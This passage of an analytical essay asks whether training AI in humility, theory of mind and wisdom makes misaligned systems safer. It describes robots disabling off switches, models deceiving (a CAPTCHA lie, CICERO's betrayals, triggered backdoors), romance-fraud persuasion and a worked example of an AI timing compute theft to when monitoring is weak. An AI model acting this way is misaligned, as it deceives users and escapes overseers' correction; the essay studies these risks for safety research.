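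The third condition is related to moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has a reason or some motivation to do it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics favoured objective moral truths and 41% favoured internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, believers in objective moral truths are more likely to reject internalism.

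Dung also argues that internalism wouldn't help even if it were true. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a machine stated that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, a strict internalist would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but this conclusion wouldn't have prevented the killings. Similarly, denying that a swindler who can explain exactly why fraud is wrong sincerely believes it wouldn't protect the people he defrauds.

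Müller and Cannon still have a point about people, who do reconsider their goals and sometimes change them. Dung suggests that people's final goals may be biological drives, such as the drive to eat, which nobody revises. But this seems to leave people with oddly few final goals. A parent who would starve so that her child could eat doesn't seem to want the child's survival as a means of satisfying her own hunger.

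### Why a good reasoner may protect its goals

Someone deciding whether to change a goal has to judge the change by the goals he has now. Suppose a swindler cares only about money and makes $100,000 a year. He could take a course that would make him compassionate, after which he would earn $40,000 a year honestly. The course would cost him $60,000 a year, so he turns it down. If he were better at predicting how it would change him, he would refuse more firmly.

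An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. But an agent might change its goals so that others will trust it, or because it already wants to be the kind of agent that cares about certain things. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximizer captured by a more powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems. The captor offers to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximizer adopts that goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximizer refuses. The maximizer agrees because there will then be more paperclips.

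Intellectual humility doesn't obviously give an agent reason to change its aims, because it is about beliefs, and a final goal isn't a belief. A swindler can doubt his memory, his judgment of strangers and his forecasts, and still want money. Humility can affect his aims if they depend on a belief, such as that his victims deserve to be cheated, but some swindlers don't rely on such beliefs.

Most people also don't know exactly what they want, and Bostrom suggests that this is why we are often happy to let our goals drift. Häggström attributes human flexibility more to confusion than to superior intelligence. If the swindler wants to be happy and has only assumed that money will make him happy, the course in compassion may look better to him. Hume thought someone who could choose his own desires would do well to choose kindness, because it is pleasant to feel, leaves good memories and makes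 other people friendly. Reflection can change much of what this swindler pursues, but his motive is still his own happiness.

An agent can also have reason to change its goals when they conflict. Petersen discusses Hortense, a character invented by the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense never cares about pain that she will feel on a future Tuesday, so she books painful surgery for Tuesdays to save a little money on anaesthetic. But once Tuesday arrives, she cares about pain as much as anyone. She therefore has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, and they have to outwit her even though she knows the whole plan. This conflict gives her a good reason to change. She could start caring about future Tuesdays or, if she could control her feelings, stop minding pain on Tuesdays. Either would end the conflict, so consistency alone doesn't tell her which to choose.

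A swindler who loves his mother but steals from her can resolve the conflict in two ways. He may stop stealing, or he may decide that he never loved her much. Reflection is more likely to improve people whose better desires are already stronger than their worse ones.

Petersen is more hopeful about machines. He argues that even "make paperclips" is too vague to program in full, because it leaves open whether staples count, or whether a paperclip counts if it is too small to hold paper or there is no paper left to hold. A machine would have to learn what its goal means, and he thinks it would look for the interpretation that best fits its other beliefs and aims. Its designers' intentions would be part of the evidence. A program that can copy itself also has no sharp boundary separating it from its successors or from the people whose plans it is carrying out. So it would try to reconcile its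 goals with theirs, and then with everyone else's, which Petersen thinks is roughly what ethical reasoning is.

The weak point in Petersen's argument is the assumption that an agent that learns where a goal came from will respect that origin. People know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway. A machine could likewise understand what its designers wanted and treat this as a historical fact. Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical, and he accepts that his argument fails if a machine can have a simple goal that it doesn't need to learn.

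### When uncertainty does restrain an agent

In one kind of case, doubt about a goal can restrain an agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is good for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance that it is worth -10. The person knows which is true and will allow the action only if it is good.

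- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.

The robot waits and has no reason to disable its off switch, because the person will stop it in exactly the cases where it would have done harm.

Now suppose the robot has a goal of its own, and acting at once gains it 10 whether the person benefits or suffers. Waiting gains it only 6 on average, because the person will stop it 40% of the time. The robot is as uncertain about what the person wants as before, and as aware of its uncertainty, but it now does better by acting at once, disabling the switch if necessary. Similarly, a surgeon who is unsure whether a patient wants an optional operation has a reason to ask if he wants what is best for the patient. If he cares only about the fee, the same uncertainty is a reason not to ask, because the patient might refuse.

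Uncertainty about the person's wishes restrains the first robot only because it is trying to satisfy them, so humility alone would not restrain it.

Even the first robot defers less as it learns. The next table shows what happens as it becomes surer that the action is good. In the last column, the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if the person is never wrong | Waiting, if the person is wrong 5% of the time |
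|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

With a person who never errs, waiting is always slightly better, but the advantage shrinks from 4 points to 0.1, and a small penalty for delay would cancel it. With a person who errs 5% of the time, the robot does better by ignoring them once it is more than 95% sure. With these payoffs, the robot should wait only while it is more likely than the person to be wrong. Ignoring the person is sometimes sensible, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, because a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

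The danger is a robot that is confident and mistaken. For example, a robot might be designed to learn what a man wants from what he buys, without allowing for the possibility that people buy things they wish they didn't. Every packet of cigarettes he buys makes it more certain that he wants to smoke. By the time he tries to stop it ordering more, it is so certain that it treats his objection as the error. More evidence won't help, because the robot misreads all of it in the same way.

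Designers could keep the robot less certain, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance, since a robot too unsure about what someone wants will keep deferring and be too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their model can learn what the person wants only by letting them decide. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then make the decision itself.

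A robot might still have a lasting reason to listen to a person who knows facts that it doesn't. Even if it knew exactly what the person wanted for dinner, it might not know that a guest is allergic to nuts. This reason would last as long as people had something to tell the robot, but only if the robot cared whether the guest fell ill.

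## What do language models show about social understanding and manipulation?

Unlike the hypothetical robots in the off-switch examples, large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) exist, and researchers can run experiments on them that they couldn't run on people. For example, they can train a model to answer like a psychopath or make it play the same game hundreds of times.

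A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. Companies then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. Much of the original text is about people who guess at each other's thoughts, so the model may learn some of how minds work, even though nobody sets out to teach it this.

### Why deliberate deception requires a model of the other person's beliefs

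A chatbot might falsely tell a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that the same sentence can have different causes. The model may lack accurate information and produce something that sounds plausible. It may agree with what the user seems to believe, because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an aim that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged.

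Only the last of these is deliberate deception. Shi and colleagues say it requires an objective, a representation that misleading the person would advance that objective, and a choice of words made for that reason. The second requirement involves theory of mind. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that a deceiver has to treat someone else's wrong belief as a step in his own plan. He therefore has to know that other people can be wrong.

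*AI Deception* (2025), a survey that borrows from studies of animal signals, defines deception more broadly. It counts a system as deceptive if its signals give someone a false belief, the person acts reasonably on that belief, and the system benefits. An orchid that attracts male wasps by looking like a female wasp roughly fits this definition, though it has no theory of mind. So a model that misleads people doesn't necessarily understand them, just as a scam worker who pastes messages from a manual may know little about his victim.

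### How well do models do on theory-of-mind tests?

Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 study in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, matched people on false-belief tasks and beat them at understanding irony. But many of these tasks were probably in its training data. When another researcher had 40 new false-belief tasks written by hand, GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

The psychologist Tomer Ullman then changed the tasks slightly. In a standard version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. In Ullman's version the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an older model, often passed the first version and failed the second, which suggests that it had learned what such stories usually look like. Later researchers found that many of these errors disappeared when they stated explicitly that people can see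 through a transparent bag, which a model that has only read about bags may not infer. Those models may have been better at reasoning about beliefs than at working out what a person could see.

*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) tested several generations of models that anyone can download. Newer models were better at reading comprehension but had not improved as much at theory of mind.

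In all these tests, a model answers questions about characters in a story. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play against an opponent instead. In one game of 150 rounds, the model played an employee who chose each round whether to work or shirk, while a program played an employer who chose whether to inspect. The program was designed to anticipate how the employee would react to the employer's choices.

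GPT-5 earned about as much as human players. Three other models earned much less until the researchers asked them to predict the employer's next move before choosing their own.

| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, after predicting first | Accuracy of its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No better than chance |
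| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |

All three models earned far more with the prompt, but only GPT-4.1 could predict its opponent. The prompt must have helped the other two in some other way, perhaps by making them change their choices more often and so harder for the program to exploit. A researcher who looked only at the payoffs would have wrongly concluded that all three had come to understand their opponent.

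But in a second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned and did better than people, which suggests that models don't merely fake this skill. Sohail and colleagues ran these tests in the second half of 2025, and companies have released much stronger models since.

### Predicting a belief and planning to change it

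A swindler has to find out what his victim believes, work out what would change her mind, and then say it, which takes more than predicting her beliefs. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, designed a game called MindGames to test whether language models can do this.

A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, say for regulating AI. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five, and the two want different things. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the target prefers C. If the target likes both speed and safety, the persuader can mention that A increases speed and that C reduces safety, and the target will switch to A. If the persuader also mentions the advantages of B, the target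 will choose B instead.

Two of the nine facts are therefore necessary and two are fatal. A persuader who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, succeeds with probability

(7/9)<sup>*n*</sup> × [1 - 2 × (6/7)<sup>*n*</sup> + (5/7)<sup>*n*</sup>].

The first part is the chance of avoiding both fatal facts, and the second is the chance of then including both necessary ones. The result peaks at about 7.5%, when *n* = 6, and telling the target everything always fails.

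In the original experiment, the target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose the best proposal given the information it had. Persuaders either saw the target's information and preferences on the screen or had to ask about them. When they had to ask, the 124 human participants succeeded 29% of the time, while OpenAI's o1-preview did no better than chance. When the information was on the screen, o1-preview succeeded 78% of the time and people only 22%.

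A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested a newer model, o3, and replaced the program with people. Some of them played a role with assigned values, while others went by their own.

| Target | What the persuader could see | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Nothing about the target | 29% | 6% |
| Program | The target's knowledge and values | 22% | 65% |
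| Person with assigned values | Nothing about the target | 34% | 51% |
| Person with assigned values | The target's knowledge and values | 35% | 66% |
| Person with own values | Nothing about the target | 37% | 43% |
| Person with own values | The target's answers to a survey | 54% | 94% |

o3 nearly always failed to persuade the program when it had to find out the target's preferences. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed twice as many facts. It behaved similarly towards the people with assigned values, asking fewer than one question every two games, yet it persuaded half of them. Moore and colleagues calculated that the facts it gave them would have persuaded the program in only 2% of those games.

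One reason is that people are more likely than the program to say what they care about without being asked, which saves the persuader the work of finding out. Being fooled also doesn't fully explain people's choices, since in 19% of the games with assigned values they chose better than the program would have, often because one option suited both sides and they were willing to switch to it.

The samples are small, and the 94% figure comes from only 18 games. The failure against the program may also be due to poor planning or memory rather than a poor understanding of minds. Still, the results show that a persuader can succeed without carefully working out what a person thinks, as the scam manuals also suggest.

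MindGames doesn't allow lying, so the persuader wins by leaving out facts that would have led the target to choose differently. Many real frauds work partly this way. Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 tests of deception in language models and found that all covered false statements, but only 18% covered misleading omissions. A model could do well on most of these tests and still be good at misleading people.

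### How persuasive are current models?

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. But a manipulator needs to be persuasive, so these experiments indicate roughly how much a model could do if someone used it to manipulate people.

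*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison of human and AI persuaders. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, the winners of a persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a £1,000 prize.

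| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (percentage points) | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Even so, no individual persuader had a larger estimated effect than the AI's average.

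In another experiment, the AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. After a conversation, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

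People don't usually debate with chatbots. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. That conversation moved opinion by 21 points.

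The covert chatbot could argue only when its topic came up, and many people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The experiment therefore shows that persuasive ability has little effect without an occasion to use it, but not that hidden arguments are weaker than open ones when people hear the same number of each. A political campaign has trouble creating occasions to persuade, but a romance scammer can create them every day by starting friendly conversations.

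*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this gap is general. Models beat experts at persuasion in studies, but Tadepalli finds no evidence that they are changing minds on a similar scale elsewhere. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that leading models also outperform campaign advertisements. Those were survey experiments too, so they don't show that models are as persuasive outside studies.

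### Do models persuade by understanding the individual?

Most of the models' persuasive advantage seems to come from writing more and faster, rather than from reading people well, so these results are not strong evidence about social understanding. Hackenburg's human debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second.

The researchers therefore slowed the AI down and limited it to messages as short as the debaters'. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. That figure compares group averages, which hide a lot of variation between conversations, but the pattern also held among the human groups.

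The claims didn't need to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. The correlation between the share of false claims and people's sense that the persuader had lied was only 0.05.

Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6 points. Similarly, in experiments that vary personalization directly, political messages that an AI tailors to the reader don't seem to work much better than a single generic message.

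None of this shows that the models lack social understanding. The slowed-down AI still tied with some of the best debaters in the world, who presumably understand people well. People also felt less understood by it than by the faster version, so the limits may have made it less able to respond to them, in addition to reducing the number of facts it could give.

MindGames suggests that giving a model personal information can make it much more persuasive. o3 persuaded 94% of people when it was given their survey answers and 43% when it wasn't. The difference was no longer statistically significant when Moore and colleagues included games they had first excluded, so it may not hold up. If it does, having information about a person matters more to a model's persuasiveness than being able to gather it. The personal details that fraud manuals tell workers to collect would supply the information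 o3 failed to elicit.

### Language models in romance fraud

Facts help in arguments about policy, but romance fraud depends on trust. Gressel and colleagues interviewed workers from scam compounds and also ran an experiment in which participants exchanged messages with a human operator and with a language model. The operator and the model followed the same instructions, based on the scammers' playbook, and the researchers told the model never to reveal that it was an AI. According to *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), the conversations lasted a week.

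Participants trusted the model more than the human. When their partner finally made a request, 46% complied if the partner was the model and 18% if it was the human. Some briefly suspected that the model wasn't human, usually because it knew so much. Popular safety filters flagged none of the conversations, presumably because a scammer who is still building trust writes much the same things as a friend would.

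This experiment is the closest to the con artist's work, but it doesn't show why the model did better. The model may have understood people's feelings, or it may just have replied promptly and warmly every time and never forgotten what they had told it. Chris's playbook prescribed much the same behavior. Complying with a request in a study is also a much smaller step than sending your savings to a stranger.

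Models could increase fraud even if they were no better than people at building trust, because they make conversations cheaper. In the earlier example of the email swindler, each reply cost $40 to deal with, so only the absurd email made a profit. If a model handles the replies for $4 each, the believable email makes about $140,000 and the absurd one $99,000. The swindler then has a reason to write believable emails and talk to everyone who answers. This is the amplifier claim applied to a person's bad aims, except that the skill, or something that serves the same purpose, comes from a machine.

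### Training models towards dark traits

In all these experiments, a human supplied the aim. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, instead tried to change the models' own inclinations by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a small set of examples. Each example paired an item from a personality questionnaire with the answer that an extremely Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic person would give. One set had only 36 items. None of the examples contained an instruction to lie or hurt anyone.

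The researchers made eight versions of each of seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, four with dark traits and four with the opposite answers. They tested all 56 with a different personality questionnaire, an empathy questionnaire, moral dilemmas, and a game in which a model could gain by misleading another player. The table shows the average results for three of the dark versions. The empathy scores run from 1 to 5, and a low score in the third column means the model's answers express more pleasure in other people's pain.

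| Version | Understanding others' feelings | Not enjoying others' pain | Lies when lying pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.62 | 4.64 | 34% |
| Machiavellian | 3.63 | 2.39 | 48% |
| Psychopathic | 3.84 | 2.89 | 51% |
| Narcissistic | 4.16 | 3.17 | 54% |

The dark versions lied more and approved more harmful actions in the dilemmas, including some that brought no greater good. They also reported more enjoyment of suffering, but no less understanding of people. This resembles the pattern in people, where dark traits go with less affective empathy but have a much weaker link with cognitive empathy. It also fits the independence claim, because the training changed the models' choices without reducing their reported understanding.

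However, the empathy scores are self-reports from models that had just been trained to fill in questionnaires as a villain would. In people, self-rated cognitive empathy barely predicts ability. Self-ratings are even less trustworthy here, because a model playing a narcissist can be expected to boast about its insight. Nobody tested whether these models could tell what people think and feel, which would have been hard because the fine-tuning left them poor at following instructions and prone to very short answers.

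The models also resemble human personality less closely than they appear to. Every dark version scored highest on Machiavellianism, even those trained to be narcissistic or psychopathic, so the training may have made the models generally bad rather than given them a specific trait. Lulla and colleagues point out that narcissistic people in their sample of 318 reported more cognitive empathy and lied more, as the narcissistic models did. But when they tested their statistical model on people whose data hadn't been used to build it, it predicted narcissism no better than guessing the average score for everyone.

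### What models do without being told

Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade, and Gressel and colleagues told their model to gain people's trust and hide that it was an AI. These experiments show what people can use models to do, but not that a model would deceive anyone without being told to.

Models differ in how far they follow such instructions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. Several leading models substantially raised people's belief in the theory, and people trusted AI more after hearing the case for the conspiracy than the case against it. But telling a model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost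 always refused to promote them. GPT-5.2 was presumably able to promote them, so its refusals came from how OpenAI had trained it to behave.

*AI Deception* similarly separates three conditions a system needs to deceive: an incentive, the capability, and circumstances that trigger the deception. Theory of mind is part of the capability. The survey also claims that systems with enough capability and incentive inevitably deceive when something triggers them, which seems too strong.

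In some cases, models have deceived people to complete a task. Shi and colleagues mention that GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment so that a person would help it with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. They also mention CICERO, an AI built to play the strategy game Diplomacy, which planned betrayals of its allies. These cases show that models can deceive people, but not how often they do.

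Nobody had trained Lulla's original models towards dark traits or told them to lie, but they still lied in 34% of the cases where they gained from it. They also failed to tell the truth in about 20% of the cases where honesty would have helped the other player with little or no loss to themselves, so some of their lies were probably careless or random answers. If the incentive explains the difference between the two rates, the chance of a gain made them lie roughly 15 percentage points more often. The stakes were imaginary, and a model may treat such a game as fiction.

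None of these experiments improved a model's social or metacognitive skill and then measured its honesty, as Ding and colleagues did with children. Sohail and colleagues improved how models played against an opponent, but the models had no chance to lie. Lulla and colleagues did count lies, but they changed the models' inclinations rather than their skill.

Researchers could combine the two by training a model to infer what people know and want, checking the improvement with a test like MindGames, and then having it talk to people in situations where lying would give it an advantage. They would need to measure how often the model lies and how often people believe the lies. In a separate condition, they would instruct it to lie, to measure how well it can lie separately from its tendency to do so.

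Suppose a model lies in 34 of 100 such situations and people believe 30% of its lies, so it deceives about 10 people. If the training raises the share of believed lies to 60%, the model would have to lie half as often for the number of people deceived to stay the same. If it lies in 25 situations, a researcher who counted only lies would report that the model had become more honest, although it would now deceive 15 people.

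## Would training a misaligned AI in these skills make it safer or more dangerous?

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) proposes training AI systems in much the same skills that wisdom researchers study in people. The psychologists and computer scientists who wrote it include Grossmann, who helped to develop the common wisdom model, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. They argue that AI has become smart without becoming wise. A language model often makes up an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and it has trouble judging what it can do and how strong its evidence is.

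### What Johnson and colleagues would train

People have many rules of thumb for hard decisions, and the rules often conflict. A doctor may believe both that she should trust her own judgment and that she should trust experts. Johnson and colleagues would train AI systems in six skills for choosing between such rules:

- intellectual humility
- deferring to those who know more
- imagining different ways that events could unfold
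- noticing what makes a situation like or unlike earlier ones
- seeking out other perspectives
- recognizing and balancing conflicting interests

One of their examples is Ron, a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has lost and works out what might have caused the loss. Ron's skill would help a demagogue as much as a reformer. Only the last skill on the list comes close to including a decent aim.

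Ordinary training rewards a model's output, so a model can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. Johnson and colleagues suggest training a model first to recognize when a situation calls for humility, and then to act humbly. Another option is to ask for both the strategy and the answer, and reward the model only if both are right. They also suggest checkpoints that make a system pause and reconsider, or get outside confirmation, when its confidence falls below some threshold.

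They would align AI with good strategies "rather than the 'right' values" because people disagree about values. Some put happiness first and others liberty, and today's values may look as wrong to later generations as some past values look to us. One strategy they propose is a bias toward inaction, where the AI avoids any action that might be harmful by any of several conflicting human norms.

But this strategy already contains a value, since it treats possible harm as a reason to hold back. The metacognitive part is learning the norms and not being overconfident about them. An AI without that value could learn the same norms to find out which violations people would overlook.

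Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that wisdom involves more than metacognition, because most models of wisdom also include concern for others. They suggest that even a selfish agent may often do best by serving the common good, as in a repeated game between business partners. They also point out that people with wise metacognition are more oriented toward the common good, and say wise AI might be too. The studies behind that finding mostly involved people who meant fairly well, though. Johnson and colleagues list as open questions whether someone could use wise AI for malicious ends, and whether greater wisdom would make this problem better or worse.

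They give three reasons for going ahead anyway: building wiser AI seems better than continuing to build more capable AI without wisdom; AI will remain a tool for some time; and robustness, explainability, cooperation and safety should reinforce one another. The first reason assumes that the skills do more good than harm, which is in dispute when the aims are wrong. The second shifts the problem to the user, since anyone can use a tool for their own aims, including a romance scammer.

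### How the skills could make a misaligned AI more dangerous

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The argument that these skills would make it more dangerous has five steps, and the evidence for them varies.

1. *Training can improve the skills without changing the aims.* There is some evidence for this. *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (2025) found that models do better at theory of mind when their answers begin by taking another person's place, and such an opening is unlikely to give a model new aims. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that switched off the part of models' internal activity associated with refusing unsafe requests. This didn't improve their theory of mind, and inside the models the two were almost unrelated.
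2. *Better prediction of people helps the AI get what it wants from them.* This is likely but less well supported. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), an AI agent that models its partner's beliefs gives clear signals when the two cooperate and misleading ones when they compete. The researchers designed the agent to do this, so it illustrates the step without proving it. Models also persuade people quite well without working out what they think, so more understanding may add less than one would expect.
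3. *Recognizing its own deception doesn't stop an AI from deceiving.* *Evolving Deception* (2026) supports this. The study had AI agents adapt as they tried to win, then asked them to assess their own conduct. In the neutral condition, agents identified every deception that a separate auditing agent had found, but they had still deceived.
4. *An AI that knows its limits makes fewer overconfident mistakes.* For a misaligned AI this is an inference. But a checkpoint that makes a system reconsider a shaky plan should work whatever the plan is for.
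5. *It also judges better when to wait or ask.* This is an inference too. Such an AI could put off a theft until nobody is looking, or avoid a question that would make people suspicious.

A made-up example shows what the last two steps could mean for safety. An AI agent at a company wants to divert computing power to a project of its own. Four out of five opportunities are risky, with a 30% chance that the company notices, and the rest are fairly safe, with a 5% chance. The AI gains 10 points if it succeeds and loses 40 if the company notices, because the company then stops the diversion and replaces the AI.

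- A risky opportunity is worth 0.7 × 10 - 0.3 × 40 = -5.
- A safe one is worth 0.95 × 10 - 0.05 × 40 = 7.5.

An overconfident AI takes every opportunity because it thinks they are all safe, while a well-calibrated AI, whose confidence matches how often it is right, takes only the safe ones.

| Opportunities so far | Successful diversions, overconfident AI | Successful diversions, calibrated AI | Chance caught, overconfident AI | Chance caught, calibrated AI |
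|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 76% | 5% |
| 17 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 99% | 16% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 100% | 63% |

The calibrated AI does less harm at first, so the training would appear to have worked in a short safety test. In the long run, it diverts computing power about 19 times before the company catches it, while the overconfident AI does so about three times.

The result depends on the gap in the company's monitoring. If every opportunity were risky, the calibrated AI would never try, while the overconfident one would still succeed about twice before getting caught. Knowing its limits therefore makes this AI safer if people always watch it closely, but more dangerous if they sometimes don't.

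### Which benefits survive if the aims are wrong?

Preventing accidents is the most dependable benefit. Johnson and colleagues expect an AI that monitors its own performance to anticipate failures and recognize high-risk moments. This should hold even for some misaligned systems. An AI that runs a chemical plant and cares only about cutting costs still has a reason to prevent explosions, because they are expensive, but not to prevent pollution that nobody will charge it for.

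Humility might also make an AI seek correction, but this benefit mostly disappears when the AI is misaligned, which is when people need it most. As in the off-switch game, uncertainty leads an AI to defer to people only if it is trying to do what they want. A misaligned AI would welcome corrections to its factual beliefs and plans, and might invite them, but it has no reason to welcome corrections to its aims.

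Exposing the AI's reasoning is a more promising benefit. If an AI can describe its own tendencies, developers may be able to find bad ones by asking. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of particular behaviours, such as taking economic risks. The models could then describe the behaviour, even though the examples never described it in words. But Johnson and colleagues caution that models often make up a plausible story when they explain how they reached an answer.

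*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's reported confidence can reveal deception. Models rated how likely each of their answers was to be true and how firmly they could defend it. For an honest speaker, these usually go together. When the models deceived, they rated their ability to defend an answer higher than its likelihood of being true. Firmness matters for victims because people who compared two deceptive answers said they would be more likely to follow the more firmly defended one 78% of the time.

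Low reported belief was a good sign of deception. When the researchers had asked for falsehoods, a randomly chosen deceptive answer had lower reported belief than a randomly chosen non-deceptive one 99% of the time in the best case. When the deception arose without such a request, the best figure was 89%. Further training towards unethical choices made one model more willing to defend its deceptive answers, without a matching rise in reported belief.

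But the method failed on some models that other researchers had trained to answer questions falsely whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a morning timestamp. When Asad and colleagues tested them, these models reported high belief in their false answers. A misaligned AI with good metacognition might also realize that its reported doubts expose it, and report something else. So this benefit may last for a while in an AI with wrong aims, but it probably depends on the AI not knowing, or not caring, how people use its answers.

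Understanding other people can also make cooperation attractive to a misaligned AI, but only while it needs them and expects them to notice cheating, as with the selfish business partner. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests focusing on communication tools that are especially useful to the honest, such as reputation systems, trusted mediators and hardware that can verify what an AI has observed. These tools don't make the AI wiser, but they should help even when its aims are wrong because they make cheating easier to notice.

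### A misunderstanding or a settled aim?

The skills look much more useful if the AI has only misunderstood what people want. Suppose a hospital tells an AI to schedule surgery so that the operating theatres cover their costs, and the AI puts patients with generous insurance ahead of sicker ones. If it is trying to do what the hospital wants, humility gives it a reason to ask whether this is what the hospital meant. Taking the perspective of a patient on the waiting list might be enough to show it the mistake. Johnson and colleagues similarly argue that people can't spell out every assumption behind a goal, so whoever carries it out has to fill the gaps with common sense.

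If the AI has come to value the income itself, it can use the same skills to predict which lists the doctors would question if it reordered them, and leave those in the proper order.

The hospital might not be able to tell these two systems apart, since both make the same mistake and apologize when someone points it out. A better test is whether the AI also corrects similar cases that nobody reviews, as it should if it had misunderstood.

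People may disagree about this training because they disagree about which kind of system is common and how much damage each kind does. Suppose the training halves the harm from systems that have misunderstood and doubles the harm from systems with settled harmful aims. If both kinds do equal harm before training, the training reduces total harm as long as more than two thirds of systems have only misunderstood. If a system with a settled harmful aim does 100 times as much harm, more than 99.5% must have only misunderstood. The two-thirds threshold may be closer to the truth for today's chatbots, whose failures are often misunderstandings, but the 99.5% threshold is closer for a very capable AI that could escape human control.

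### Could the training change the aims after all?

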